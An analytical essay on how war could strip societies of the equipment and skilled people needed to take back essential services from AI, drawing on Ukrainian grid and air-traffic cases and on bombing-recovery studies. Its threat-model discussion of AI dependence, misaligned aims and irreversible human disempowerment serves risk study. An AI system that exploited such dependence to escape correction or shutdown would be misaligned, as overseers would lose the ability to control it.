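# Wartime loss of human fallback capacity and irreversible dependence on AI

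## What human fallback capacity is, and why war might remove it

Human fallback capacity is the equipment, skilled people and procedures that would let a society take over a task an AI system now does. Several writers on AI risk have asked how societies might lose this capacity slowly, through disuse. A war could remove it much faster. For example, shelling could wreck control rooms and staff could die or flee while an AI system keeps the service going. If nobody then restores the fallback capacity, the country will come out of the war unable to do without the AI system, though it may never have decided to rely on it.

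On a regional power grid, for example, operators open and close circuit breakers to route current around a damaged line, to shed load when generation falls short, and to restore power to districts after a blackout. If an AI system does this work and the grid company wants to take it back, the company needs equipment that a person can operate: breakers with a local handle or panel, meters that someone can read, and a radio or telephone link between substations that does not run through the AI system. It needs people who know the grid well enough to judge which line will overload if they close a given breaker, and enough of them to cover the night shift. It also needs procedures, such as diagrams, switching orders, and rules on who may energise a line while a repair crew is working on it. These must match the network as it now stands, because a pre-war diagram that omits a wartime bypass could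 get a lineworker killed.

The company needs all three at once. Experienced operators cannot run a substation by hand if it has no manual controls, and a crew that has never run the network can do little with intact controls. Fallback capacity therefore depends more on the weakest component than on the total of all three, and a war that destroys any one of them can disable the whole. Operators are harder to replace than diagrams, because surviving operators can redraw a lost diagram, but diagrams alone are not enough to train a new operator.

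Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give nearly the same list in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis of how AI might contribute to permanent catastrophe. They argue that independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures make it less disruptive to interrupt an AI system. They add that a society that keeps its equipment and experts may still fail to mobilise them because communications or lines of authority have broken down. For the grid, the procedures therefore have to cover who gives the order to switch by hand and how that order reaches the substation.

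### The argument in five links

The argument that a war could end in lasting dependence on AI runs as follows:

1. War removes human fallback capacity for some essential task.
2. An AI system fills the gap.
3. People do not rebuild the capacity when the fighting stops.
4. Withdrawing the AI system becomes too costly.
5. People can then no longer correct the system's errors, or any aims it has that its makers and users did not intend.

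There is no known case in which a war left a society unable to run an essential service, and the society gave the service to an AI system and later could not take it back. Even for peacetime, the evidence is thin. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence on how gradual AI risks will play out.

Each link also has to hold given the ones before it, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest. If each of the five links had an even chance, the whole chain would have a chance of about 3 per cent. That figure is only an illustration of the multiplication, since nobody has measured any of the five probabilities. The links also share causes, so a severe war would raise several of the probabilities together. For example, a war long enough to strip control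 rooms of their staff will probably also leave the state short of money to replace them.

The closest published statement of the first steps in this argument comes from Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), whose *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* covers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct war between great powers. They suggest that prolonged conflict in a fragile state may wear down its institutions and so make it attractive to replace people with AI systems in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. They call this pathway plausible but dependent on context. It is part of the hypothesis they consider the most speculative of their three, and they decline to quantify it. Their main concern is that a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, would gain information and autonomy, rather than what would happen to the skills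 of the people it replaces.

Many things could stop the chain at this early stage. Manual controls may survive because they are far from the front. The government may exempt grid operators from conscription, and wartime outages may give crews more practice in switching by hand than they ever had. AI may also be unable to take over the work. The AI system draws power from the grid it switches and needs working data links, so the attack that destroys the control room may also cut off the AI. Kempkey and colleagues say the effect could be much smaller, or even reverse, if AI helps the remaining staff but leaves decisions to them.

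The pressure to replace people altogether is probably strongest inside the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will inevitably judge AI systems to be faster and potentially cheaper than human operators, and that refusing to adopt them may look irresponsible. "Inevitably" seems too strong, because commanders also want weapons and support systems that behave predictably, which Kempkey and colleagues treat as a real counterweight to speed.

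People might not rebuild this capacity after the war, partly because they learn by doing the work. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that delegation, the handing of tasks to an AI system, allocates both current work and opportunities to learn. The paper distinguishes what a person can do, how far that person has come to rely on AI, and how much work the person actually hands over. On the grid, the amount of work handed over jumps during the war. If it stays high, trainees do not get enough practice at the console, and older staff lose what they know through skill decay (the decline of an ability that people do not practise). *Adaptive Complementarity* does not oppose delegation in general, since handing over routine work can free people to acquire more valuable expertise. It recommends comparing the efficiency gained now with the difference in capability later.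 A government with half its cities without power will be far more concerned with efficiency now. Wartime delegation does not lead to this lasting loss of skill if the government pays for training anyway, insists on hand controls in rebuilt substations, or gives human crews regular shifts while the AI system stands by.

The fourth link concerns withdrawal cost, which is what a society loses between switching off an AI system and restoring its service by other means. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can retain legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet still find intervention difficult because it has no workable alternative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the result on a larger scale "irreversible entanglement". A society would lose less if it could import power from a neighbour, withdraw the system one district at a time, or count on the public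 to tolerate a year of rationed electricity. A second AI system from a different supplier would also reduce the loss, but the country would still depend on AI.

Depending on an AI system leaves plenty of room for correction if the system works and its operators can repair it. Engineers can patch the grid controller or restrict its permissions while it keeps running, and in most cases that would be enough. Fallback capacity matters when repair in place fails, or when nobody trusts the system enough to leave it running during the repair. The hardest case is correlated failure, in which many AI systems fail or misbehave at the same time for a shared reason, because the replacement system might have the same fault. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described the danger of correlated failure.

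### Dependence, loss of control and two kinds of irreversibility

A society depends on an AI system when withdrawing it would cause serious harm because nothing else could take over its work in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* gives the civilian example of a system that monitors hospital reports, wastewater and environmental sensors for early signs of an outbreak and becomes a single point of dependence. A health ministry that relies on such a system may still be able to decide what it looks for, overrule its alarms and hire someone else to improve it. People begin to lose control when they can no longer do these things in practice.

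Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to see how dependence can turn into loss of control. They write the capacity to intervene in an AI process as a function of six factors:

- whether people can locate the process;
- whether they can observe what it does;
- whether someone has effective authority to act;
- whether they can isolate or interrupt the relevant parts;
- how far important functions depend on the system;
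- how much independent fallback capacity exists.

The function has no specified form and no calibrated values, so it is effectively a checklist. It still helps show that the wartime argument depends on the last two factors and can hold even when the first four are intact. The grid company may know exactly where the AI system runs, see everything it does, have full authority over it and be able to shut it down, but still leave it running because the region would lose power. The fallback must also be "independent", because a manual control room in the same building as the servers could be destroyed in the same fire.

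Not all dependence is a problem. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes the term "governable dependence" for dependence that people can observe, that suits the role, and that preserves the human abilities still needed. It also warns that a person can stay formally "in the loop" while their practical ability to supervise or recover changes over time. A shift supervisor who approves every switching action but could no longer plan one would fit that description, as would a ministry that counts its licensed operators but never has them run the grid.

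*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also sets a demanding standard for the worst outcome, permanent human disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence, temporary delegation or a finite interruption of control is not enough. The paper distinguishes how much effective influence people have at a given time (*H*, on a notional scale from 0 to 1) from the probability that they avoid permanent loss of influence, given some hazardous process (*Q*). In the first winter after a war, *H* might be low because AI systems run the grid, the railways and rationing, but *Q* could still be high if the technical colleges are open and thousands of engineers are on their way home. A low value of either would be a bad sign but would not prove that the loss was permanent.

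Even if the first four links all held, they would show only deep dependence by this standard. The definition also concerns humanity as a whole, and foreign engineers could retrain the operators of one ruined country. A regional war would therefore lead to permanent disempowerment only if it became much wider or if outside help never came.

A change is strictly irreversible if people cannot undo it by any means, as with extinction. It is practically irreversible if they could undo it, but only with expense, hardship or delay that no government is likely to accept. No change to the grid is strictly irreversible, because people built hand-switched networks before and could build them again. But several years of rationing and accidents while they learned might stop them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a peacetime version called enfeeblement, in which a society may dismantle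 the skills and institutions it needs to function without AI so thoroughly that reversal becomes "practically impossible", even after the risks have become apparent.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, sets a similar limit when he considers whether humanity might no longer have "any ways out that it is plausibly willing to take". But willingness can change. A government that rejects two years of rationing while the AI system works well might accept it after the system has caused a disaster. Calling dependence practically irreversible is therefore a judgement about politics as much as engineering, and it can be wrong.

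A country's failure to restore manual operation within ten years of a war also does not show that the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of permanence must explain why the realistic routes back would stay closed, and cannot rest on a failure to recover by some date.

### Gradual disempowerment and what a war adds

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that societies could lose influence to AI without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought to run. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials cannot ignore them entirely. As AI replaces people in one role after another, this dependence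 fades, and people's votes and purchases lose influence too. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, because firms and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that do not. Losses in one area also spread to others, as when companies enriched by AI lobby for rules that favour more of it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction.

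Two of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe bear directly on war. States that rely on people for defence may fall behind rivals that give AI more power. Firms and individuals may also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over ("anticipatory disinvestment"). After a war, a young person choosing a trade might reasonably decide against grid operation for that reason alone, before anyone had decided to leave the work to AI for good.

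War can remove human fallback capacity faster than disuse can. Disuse takes years, during which retired operators can still teach, old panels remain in storage, and someone has time to notice the loss. Bombardment can remove both the panels and the operators within weeks. The wartime route also needs less capable AI than the peacetime one, at least at the moment when AI fills the gap. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI displacing people by outcompeting them, but if bombardment has already destroyed the human alternative, a mediocre system may be enough.

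In some ways, wartime loss may be easier to reverse than slow disuse. Slow disuse is hard to see, whereas everyone knows when a control room burned down, and reconstruction plans usually begin with a list of what the war destroyed. A public that remembers running its own grid may also want to run it again.

Critics of gradual disempowerment have raised objections that apply unevenly to the wartime case. According to thezvi, the economist Tyler Cowen resists the argument because he assumes that people will own, and so control, every AI system. thezvi answers that many owners will let their systems act autonomously because it is more efficient. After a war, ownership would give a country less control than Cowen assumes, since a grid company can own its AI system and still be unable to switch it off. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios take uninterrupted technological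 progress for granted and ignore how society shapes the use of technology. A war is a drastic interruption, but the five links require AI to keep running, not to keep improving. The chain can begin only where the fighting spares the AI system's servers, power supply and data links but destroys the equipment that people would have used instead.

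## How war removes equipment that people could operate by hand

An AI system and a human crew need most of the same equipment to run a power grid, so a missile that burns out a transformer hinders both. The argument about dependence concerns the parts that only people use, such as breaker handles and gauge panels. Shelling is unlikely to destroy these parts and spare the other equipment, because a shell that wrecks a panel will usually wreck the breaker next to it. The human controls are more likely to disappear afterwards, when the power company replaces what it lost.

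Suppose a rocket damages one of a grid company's substations. The site could be repaired, but the company strips it for relays, coils and switches to keep its other substations running, and what remains is scrap. When the company needs more parts, it may find that the manufacturer stopped making them years ago or that the factory has also been attacked. It then buys whatever a supplier can deliver this month, or accepts what a foreign donor has in a warehouse. When a city has no power, engineers care much more about how soon equipment will arrive than about how it is controlled. The new switchgear may have no local controls, or it may have a touchscreen that stops working when the substation's computer fails.

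That last step is far from certain, because many modern breakers still have a button on the cabinet and a way to open them by hand, and the company can specify both when it orders. It can also add a panel later, although this may mean switching off a substation that has just come back into service.

Losing the manual handle makes operators dependent on AI only if AI also takes control of the equipment. Digital equipment carries a command electronically instead of through a mechanical linkage, but an operator can still stand in front of it and press a button. Under remote control, an operator in a control centre sends the command over a network. Under AI control, software chooses which breaker to open and when. A grid can be fully digital and remotely controlled without any AI, in which case its operators depend on computers and data links but still make every switching decision. Even under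 AI control, a workstation from which a trained operator could take over would count as fallback capacity.

Buying remotely controlled switchgear in wartime makes later AI control easier, because an AI system can run a grid only if the breakers accept commands over a network. Once the handles for working the breakers on site are gone, human operators have to send their commands over the same network as the AI system, so a single fault could stop both.

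### The attack on Ukrainian electricity distributors in December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state actors, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The distributors used remote control, and no AI system was involved, but the case shows what people could do by hand after an attack had disabled the remote control.

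The attackers began with emails carrying Word and Excel files. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the North American electricity industry's security centre and a security training institute, reconstructs what followed. When staff opened the files and enabled macros, malware called BlackEnergy 3 gave the attackers access to the office network. They stole passwords and used them to enter the network that controlled the substations, apparently without having to pass a second login check. They probably spent at least six months inside, and learned to use three distribution management systems, the software each company used to run its network.

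Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes the afternoon of the attack. At about half past three, operators at the distributor in Chernivtsi saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers. Around the same time, the attackers sent commands to the Kyiv region's distributor from their own computer. Half an hour later, they took over the screens at a third company. E-ISAC and SANS stress that the attackers opened the breakers with the companies' own control software, much as an operator would have, and that malware did not directly cause the blackout.

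The attackers also tried to stop the operators from closing the breakers again. Each substation had converters that passed commands from the control centre's network to the local equipment. The attackers made the converters useless by overwriting their built-in software. Even if the companies had recovered their workstations at once, they could not have used them to close the breakers. The attackers also disabled computers at the companies with a program called KillDisk, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

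So crews drove to the substations and worked by hand. Idaho National Laboratory says power was restored in six hours, and the Kyiv region's distributor reported an outage of three hours. E&E News, an American energy news service, reported in 2016 that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. It quoted a US official who credited crews that "knew where to go" and could find the tripped breakers. The companies must also have had some way of directing the work while their phones and screens were failing.

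More than two months after power was restored, the distributors still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations manually, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The number of substations involved is uncertain. The laboratory counts more than 50, while E-ISAC and SANS give a minimum of 27 and suspect that the true number is higher. It almost certainly is, since their own summary lists 30 at the Kyiv region's distributor alone.

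A second attack followed a year later, cutting power to a substation belonging to Ukrenergo, the national transmission company, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016. The attackers used malware designed to disrupt the grid and impede its recovery. Slowik (2018) records that Ukrenergo switched to manual mode and began restoring power in 30 minutes.

Both attacks disabled the automation and left the manual controls intact, which is the opposite of what would have to happen for the dependence argument to hold. A cyberattack can damage only what the computer network reaches, so it is a poor way to destroy manual controls. If an AI system had been choosing the switching actions in 2015, the same crews could probably have closed the same breakers. That inference is fairly safe for the equipment but less safe for the crews, who had experience of a grid that people ran. The attacks were also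 small. E-ISAC and SANS rate the 2015 outage as low in its effect on the power system as a whole, and a company with enough vans for 50 substations might not have enough for a thousand.

More automated grids might not have this option. The three distributors were automated enough for attackers to open their breakers remotely, which E-ISAC and SANS think made them attractive targets, but crews could still undo the damage by hand on site. Ukrainian utilities were also used to blackouts from ordinary equipment failures and kept trucks ready for them. A company with newer substations and fewer breakdowns has less reason to pay for trucks and crews, so it could have too few people to operate its breakers by hand even if every breaker allowed it. E-ISAC and SANS judge that the attackers' methods would work in other countries but that the impact might differ. Any estimate of how much worse it would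 be in a highly automated grid is informed guesswork.

### Replacing equipment in Ukraine since 2022

The full-scale invasion of 2022 caused far more physical destruction. Most Russian strikes on the electricity system hit transmission facilities rather than power stations, according to the US Congressional Research Service briefing *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*. The strikes concentrated on substations and on large power transformers, which are hard to replace. Others hit factories that made replacement grid equipment, and the links through which Ukraine exchanges electricity with the rest of Europe.

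The strikes on factories fit the second step of the grid company's story, in which spares run out and the company has to buy whatever it can get. But replacing a transformer is weak evidence about manual control, because a transformer changes the voltage whether a person or a computer runs the substation. People's ability to run the substation by hand depends more on the breakers and panels around the transformer.

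Some manual controls remained in use. The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers attribute Ukraine's resilience to cyberattacks partly to operators' skilled use of manual overrides when they could not see the full state of their control systems. These observers also credit familiarity with Russian tactics, careful security and foreign technical help. This does not establish whether equipment installed since 2022 has the same overrides as the equipment it replaced. Checking that would require reviewing purchase specifications or visiting substations, because a count of delivered transformers would not show which manual controls were installed.

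Rebuilding can also reduce what people can operate by hand, because a country can usually install batteries and solar panels faster than it can rebuild a large thermal power station. Batteries and solar panels feed the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current by switching it thousands of times a second. A worker can disconnect an inverter by hand but cannot do the switching. The more a grid relies on inverters, the less of it people can run without computers. This is dependence on digital control rather than on AI, since ordinary software with fixed rules can run an inverter and a person can set its output.

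Communications are a clearer case of wartime dependence. Since 2022 Ukraine's armed forces and many civilian services have relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, where fighting has damaged cables and mobile masts. A terminal needs only electricity and a view of the sky, and a unit can have it working soon after it arrives. On 24 July 2025 the service failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units along the front lost their connections. SpaceX blamed a failure in its internal software.

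No technician in Ukraine could have repaired that fault, because a foreign company owns the satellites and the software that runs the network. In this respect Starlink is further from local manual operation than any substation. The outage was also a correlated failure, since one fault disabled terminals everywhere at once. But Starlink users depend on a supplier and a network, not on AI. Ukrainians still decide what to send over it, and if it disappeared they would need cables, masts, radios or another satellite service, none of which requires AI. As with Starlink, an AI system adopted quickly during a war can become essential before anyone has built an alternative.

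At the start of 2022, Ukraine's state air traffic service ran four regional control centres and 17 control towers. Almost three years into the war, the service's director, Andrii Yarmak, told Airports International that the fighting had severely affected this infrastructure and that full restoration would cost about $230 million. His recovery programme allows one to two years to reopen a few routes and airports, and at least four years to return to pre-war scope and capacity.

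The destruction of Ukraine's air traffic control equipment was severe, but no AI system took over, because Ukraine had closed its airspace to civil flights and there was almost no civil traffic to control. The air traffic service has kept its controllers in practice on simulators at least once every two months. A country can leave civil flights suspended when people have other ways to travel, as Ukrainians do with trains and roads. It can hardly suspend electricity or water, so the pressure to accept a quick replacement will be greatest for those services.

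### Whether physical destruction lasts

A 2002 study by the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein is the best-known evidence that bombed places tend to be rebuilt, which makes it less likely that manual equipment would stay lost simply because nobody could afford to rebuild. They followed 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted, about 2.2 million in total, and two-thirds of their productive capacity. About 80 per cent of the cities in the sample escaped almost untouched, which gave the economists a large comparison group.

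They asked how much of a shock to a city's share of the population remained after the war. In their model, a fraction ρ (rho) of any shock survives from one period to the next. This gives a simple prediction:

growth from 1947 to 1960 = (ρ − 1) × wartime shock + other influences

If the damage is permanent, ρ equals 1 and the shock has no effect on later growth. If the city recovers completely, ρ equals 0 and each percentage point lost in the war comes back afterwards, so the coefficient on the shock is −1. Because a city's wartime growth might partly reflect trends that began before the bombing, Davis and Weinstein used only the part that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident.

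The estimated coefficient was −1.048, indicating close to complete recovery within 15 years. After adjusting for each city's prewar growth, the estimate was −0.76 for 1960, meaning that cities had regained about three-quarters of the loss, and −1.03 for 1965. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer. Government reconstruction money helped only a little, partly because there was little of it and rural areas received a disproportionate share.

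A city could regain its population but do entirely different work. Davis and Weinstein (2004), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, partly tested whether this happened, using data on eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities. A typical city recovered its population, its share of manufacturing and even the industries it had before the war. This is the closest the bombing research comes to addressing fallback capacity, but it leaves much of the question open, because a town that makes steel again may do so with different furnaces, fewer workers and new controls.

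Vietnam was a harder test because it was much poorer. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 districts by the number of American bombs, missiles and rockets dropped per square kilometre. About 70 per cent of the tonnage fell on a tenth of the districts. Planners may have chosen targets partly for their wealth or poverty, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so Miguel and Roland used the border between North and South Vietnam. Diplomats had placed it at the 17th parallel during Cold War negotiations, and the heaviest bombing fell near it. Distance from the border therefore predicted how much bombing a district received, for reasons largely unrelated to its economy.

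Miguel and Roland found no lasting harm to poverty, consumption, electricity supply, literacy or population density. In their preferred estimate, an average level of bombing, compared with none, raised the 1999 poverty rate by less than one percentage point, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. Bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s and then to have caught up. Their *Corrigendum* (2023) fixed an error in the 2011 paper that had placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north. The estimates changed modestly, and the main findings remained.

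American bombing in the late 1960s destroyed 59 per cent of North Vietnam's power plants, yet Miguel and Roland found that by 1999 heavily bombed districts across Vietnam had better access to electricity than others. They call this "leapfrogging" and suggest that the rebuilt districts may have gained from newer equipment, or that the state may have invested more than the war had destroyed, perhaps as a political reward. Under either explanation, electricity service recovered, but the old equipment may not have been restored. If a country rebuilt its grid under AI control and connected every village, it would score perfectly on access to electricity even if no human operator could run any of the grid.

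Neither study measured whether the old way of working returned. Population, poverty and access to electricity can all recover while people lose the ability to run a service by hand. The studies are also hard to apply to AI, because Japan in 1950 and Vietnam in 1980 had no alternative to human workers and had to train people to restore production. A country that can hand the work to AI might recover its production without that training. Recovery also took 15 to 25 years, long enough for much of a pre-war workforce to retire, so a grid could be fully restored when few of its former operators are left to run it.

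The general pattern of recovery has exceptions. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research showing that Tokyo as a whole recovered from firebombing, but damaged neighbourhoods had slightly worse social and economic outcomes decades later. Miguel and Roland mention that later work on German cities found some signs that heavy bombing could change a city's long-term growth. They also take the high poverty in Quang Tri, Vietnam's most heavily bombed province, in 1999 as a tentative hint that the effects of extreme destruction may last. In *Apocalypse Laos*, Riaño and Valencia question how widely the findings of recovery apply and describe the legacy of the bombing of Laos as devastating.

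The evidence gives little support to the idea that bombing alone leaves a country without hand-operated equipment decades after a war. If the equipment is still missing by then, it is more likely that the people who rebuilt the grid chose something else or could not find anyone to operate the old equipment. Fabian Waldinger's comparison of German university departments that lost buildings with those that lost scientists suggests that people are much harder to replace than buildings.

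## How war removes the people who know the work

During a war, a grid company can lose operators to death, career-ending injury or military service, and others may leave the country with their families. The technical college that trains their replacements may also close or lose its teachers to the front. This halts the training pipeline, meaning the teachers, courses, licences and supervised work that turn beginners into skilled staff.

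Demobilisation directly reverses only the transfer to military work. An operator who spent three years in the infantry can be back at the console within weeks of discharge, though out of practice and perhaps tempted by a better-paid job elsewhere. One who spent those years running generators for a brigade may come back more capable. Emigrants may also return, but no government can order them to. The end of the fighting can even start a new wave of departures, because men whom the state had forbidden to leave can then join wives and children who have settled abroad.

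Training can restart as soon as there are teachers and students, but the people who would have trained during the war are still missing. If a college closes for four years, the company that hires its graduates will be short four classes for as long as their careers would have lasted, unless the college later trains extra people.

Some skilled staff also work in places that armies attack. *ATCOS and ATM facilities in conflict zones* (2026), by the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), describes an air strike that destroyed the top of the control tower at Sana'a airport in Yemen on 26 December 2024. The strike injured two controllers, who went on guiding an arriving aircraft. The law of war protects civilian controllers, but an attacker may treat the building they work in as a military objective if it contributes to military action. An attacker could make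 the same argument about a substation that supplies an arms factory.

### Ukraine's skilled workforce

Ukraine has lost people in all four ways since 2022. In late 2025 the UN refugee agency counted between five and six million Ukrainian refugees, from a country of about 41 million before the invasion. Most of the adults are women, because for three and a half years Ukraine barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. In August 2025 the government let men aged 18 to 22 leave, and the number of them arriving in Poland and Germany rose sharply. People usually start a trade at about that age, so Ukraine is losing trainees as well as current workers.

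In 2025, more than half of firms in monthly surveys by the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting, a think tank in Kyiv, named a shortage of workers as an obstacle to their business.

Ukrainian officials said that about 160 energy workers had been killed and more than 300 injured by late 2025. Repair crews are especially at risk because Russian forces sometimes strike the same site twice. Even so, the deaths are a small fraction of the workforce. DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, alone employs more than 50,000 people, and several thousand of its staff have served in the armed forces. Conscription has therefore probably taken far more electricity workers from their jobs than Russian attacks have. It would have taken even more if Ukraine did not let employers it classes as critical exempt some of their staff, usually up to half, but more in some sectors.

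Such totals are a poor guide to fallback capacity. An electricity distributor that loses a twentieth of its staff may run almost as well as before, or it may lose everyone who knows how to restart a blacked-out district by hand. Older engineers probably hold much of that knowledge, and they are less likely than their younger colleagues to be at the front. But they are closer to retirement, and a long war leaves them fewer trainees to teach.

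People who leave the country do not always lose their skills. Ukrainian airlines moved abroad when the war grounded them at home, and *Ukraine is preparing to resume flights, but domestic airlines may not wait*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that foreign contracts let them keep their staff, certificates and airworthy aircraft. In July 2026, 27 private airlines still operated 152 aircraft. Pilots can stay in practice by flying for foreign customers, but air traffic controllers have more trouble doing this because each is authorized to work in a particular section of airspace.

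### The civil air traffic controllers

Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian aircraft on 24 February 2022. In April 2023 Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, forecast that restrictions might last until 2029. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraerorukh* (2023) reported that Ukraine's state air traffic service disputed this and expected the airspace to reopen once the war ended. Civil flights had not resumed by autumn 2026.

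The length of the closure matters because controllers have to keep working to stay qualified. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015), a controller holds a rating for a type of work, such as guiding aircraft around an airport or directing them by radar between airports. The controller also holds a unit endorsement, which permits work in a specific sector or at a specific position. The endorsement lasts at most three years. To extend it, the controller must have worked a minimum number of hours, taken refresher training and passed an assessment. If it expires, the controller must complete the unit's course again. A controller who hasn't used a rating for four years must also be assessed at a training organisation before starting that course. New holders of a student licence face the same requirement after one year.

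Under those limits, every endorsement that was valid on the day of the invasion would have expired by February 2025, and the four-year mark would have passed in February 2026. These dates are only a calculation, because Ukraine is outside the EU and may have granted wartime exemptions. But its own rules follow the EU's closely. НСЦ Украероруху's *Catalog 2026* (2026), from the air traffic service's training centre, uses the same provision numbers and lists courses for gaining or restoring an airport rating. These courses take 121 to 315 days, depending on the person and on whether the rating includes radar work. A beginner first needs a basic course of 143 to 360 days, so a new airport controller trains for between about nine months and almost two years before working in a real tower.

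This last stage is the hardest to provide while the airspace is closed, because trainees normally finish by handling real aircraft while an instructor watches, and Ukraine has no civil flights for them to handle. Experienced controllers lose practice too. The EU aviation safety agency's *Review of Aviation Safety Issues Arising from the war in Ukraine* (2022) warned European aviation in general that skills and knowledge fade during long absences, especially for complex tasks, as happened during the Covid-19 pandemic. Lesia Hryhorieva, who heads Ukraine's Department of Aerodromes and Airports, made a similar point about airport staff in a statement from Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency.

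The closure also cut off the money for wages, since the air traffic service had relied on charges for guiding civil flights. Its director, Andrii Yarmak, told Airports International that the service temporarily suspended employment contracts in every category of staff. In November 2022 Eurocontrol's member states set up a voluntary fund to keep the service running, and Yarmak believes Ukraine's air navigation system would not have survived without it.

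Aviation Week's *How Eurocontrol Is Planning To One Day Reopen Ukraine’s Airspace* describes a plan to keep controllers in practice, which the fund has helped pay for. Eurocontrol's centre at Maastricht trains the controllers who direct aircraft between airports, and ENAC, a French civil aviation school, trains those who handle approaches and towers. The plan began with a trial group of 20, who would then train their colleagues in Ukraine, with the aim of having 200 controllers ready when civil flights resumed. Romania's air traffic service gave additional training to three groups of 14 in 2024. Eurocontrol expected Ukraine to reopen with less capacity than before the war, so a smaller workforce might be enough at first.

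Some European states wanted to go further and let Ukrainian controllers handle real traffic in those states' centres. EASA assessed the proposals in a note after it and the European Commission received questions about sending Ukrainian controllers abroad. The difficulty was partly legal, because the 2015 regulation had no procedure for accepting licences from outside the EU, according to the preamble to a later regulation. EASA's note therefore also covered a planned mechanism for crediting foreign qualifications towards an EU licence.

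Working abroad would have drawbacks even if it were legal. A controller who spent three years directing aircraft over Poland would be in far better practice than one who visited a simulator every two months, but would probably still need a course on the Ukrainian sector before working there. The controller might also stay in Poland. The preamble to the later regulation lists a shortage of controllers as one cause of delays in the EU, so a host country would have good reason to offer a permanent job.

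By 2026 the simulator training had become a long-term commitment. In March the State Aviation Administration of Ukraine (2026) wrote to its Estonian counterpart that the fund was still the "sole source of financial support" for Ukraine's air navigation services and paid for core staff's wages and training. The fund had provided more than €115.1 million for 2023 to 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Eurocontrol decides to extend operations of ATM Solidarity Fund for Ukraine*. Its members have extended it for 2027 and 2028. Neither the letter nor the extension announcement gives the number of controllers still qualified.

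Nobody has set a date for reopening the airports. In March 2026 a ministry formed a working group on the airports, with Yarmak among its members, and UNN's *A working group has been established in Ukraine to resume airport operations* (2026) lists the availability of qualified staff among the conditions for resuming flights. In *Робоча група створена, але польоти не відновлені*, by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, the ministry said the airspace would stay closed until martial law ended, and the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse pointed out that earlier working groups had not led to a reopening. Later in the year the government seemed more willing to consider flights during the war. UNN's *Ukraine is preparing airports to resume flights* reports that two state airports were assessing risks and preparing shelters, and that officials were considering airports in the west for the first cargo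 flights.

The controllers' case shows how quickly formal qualifications can expire when work stops, and that outside funding can slow the loss. That funding comes to about €29 million a year, which also covers repairs and maintenance. The case applies less well to a service that an AI system keeps running. Ukraine's neighbours have been paying for controllers whom everyone expects to need again. If an AI system had been guiding aircraft over Ukraine since 2022, its neighbours might have seen less reason to pay for controllers who had no work.

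### How long a loss of experts lasts

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of people with the loss of buildings at German and Austrian universities, which suffered both. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents. Some departments lost many of their leading researchers, such as the physicist Max Born at Göttingen, while others lost nobody. Allied bombing later destroyed the facilities of some departments and left others intact.

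Waldinger measured the output of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments from the 1920s to 1980 by their scientific publications. He compared the change in output at departments that had lost many scientists, or much of their space, with the change at departments that had lost little or nothing. This comparison removes influences that affected all departments alike, such as the collapse of German science at the end of the war.

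In the short run, losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread between departments), while losing 10 per cent of its facilities lowered it by only 0.05. The bombed departments had caught up by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost half a century after the dismissals began. One reason was that they hired weaker scientists afterwards, probably because good researchers prefer to work with each other.

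Their own state dismissed these scientists, and many emigrated and continued their careers in Britain or the United States, so the study is closer to a case of forced emigration than of war deaths. The difference probably matters little to the department, which loses its staff either way, but a government can try to persuade emigrants to return.

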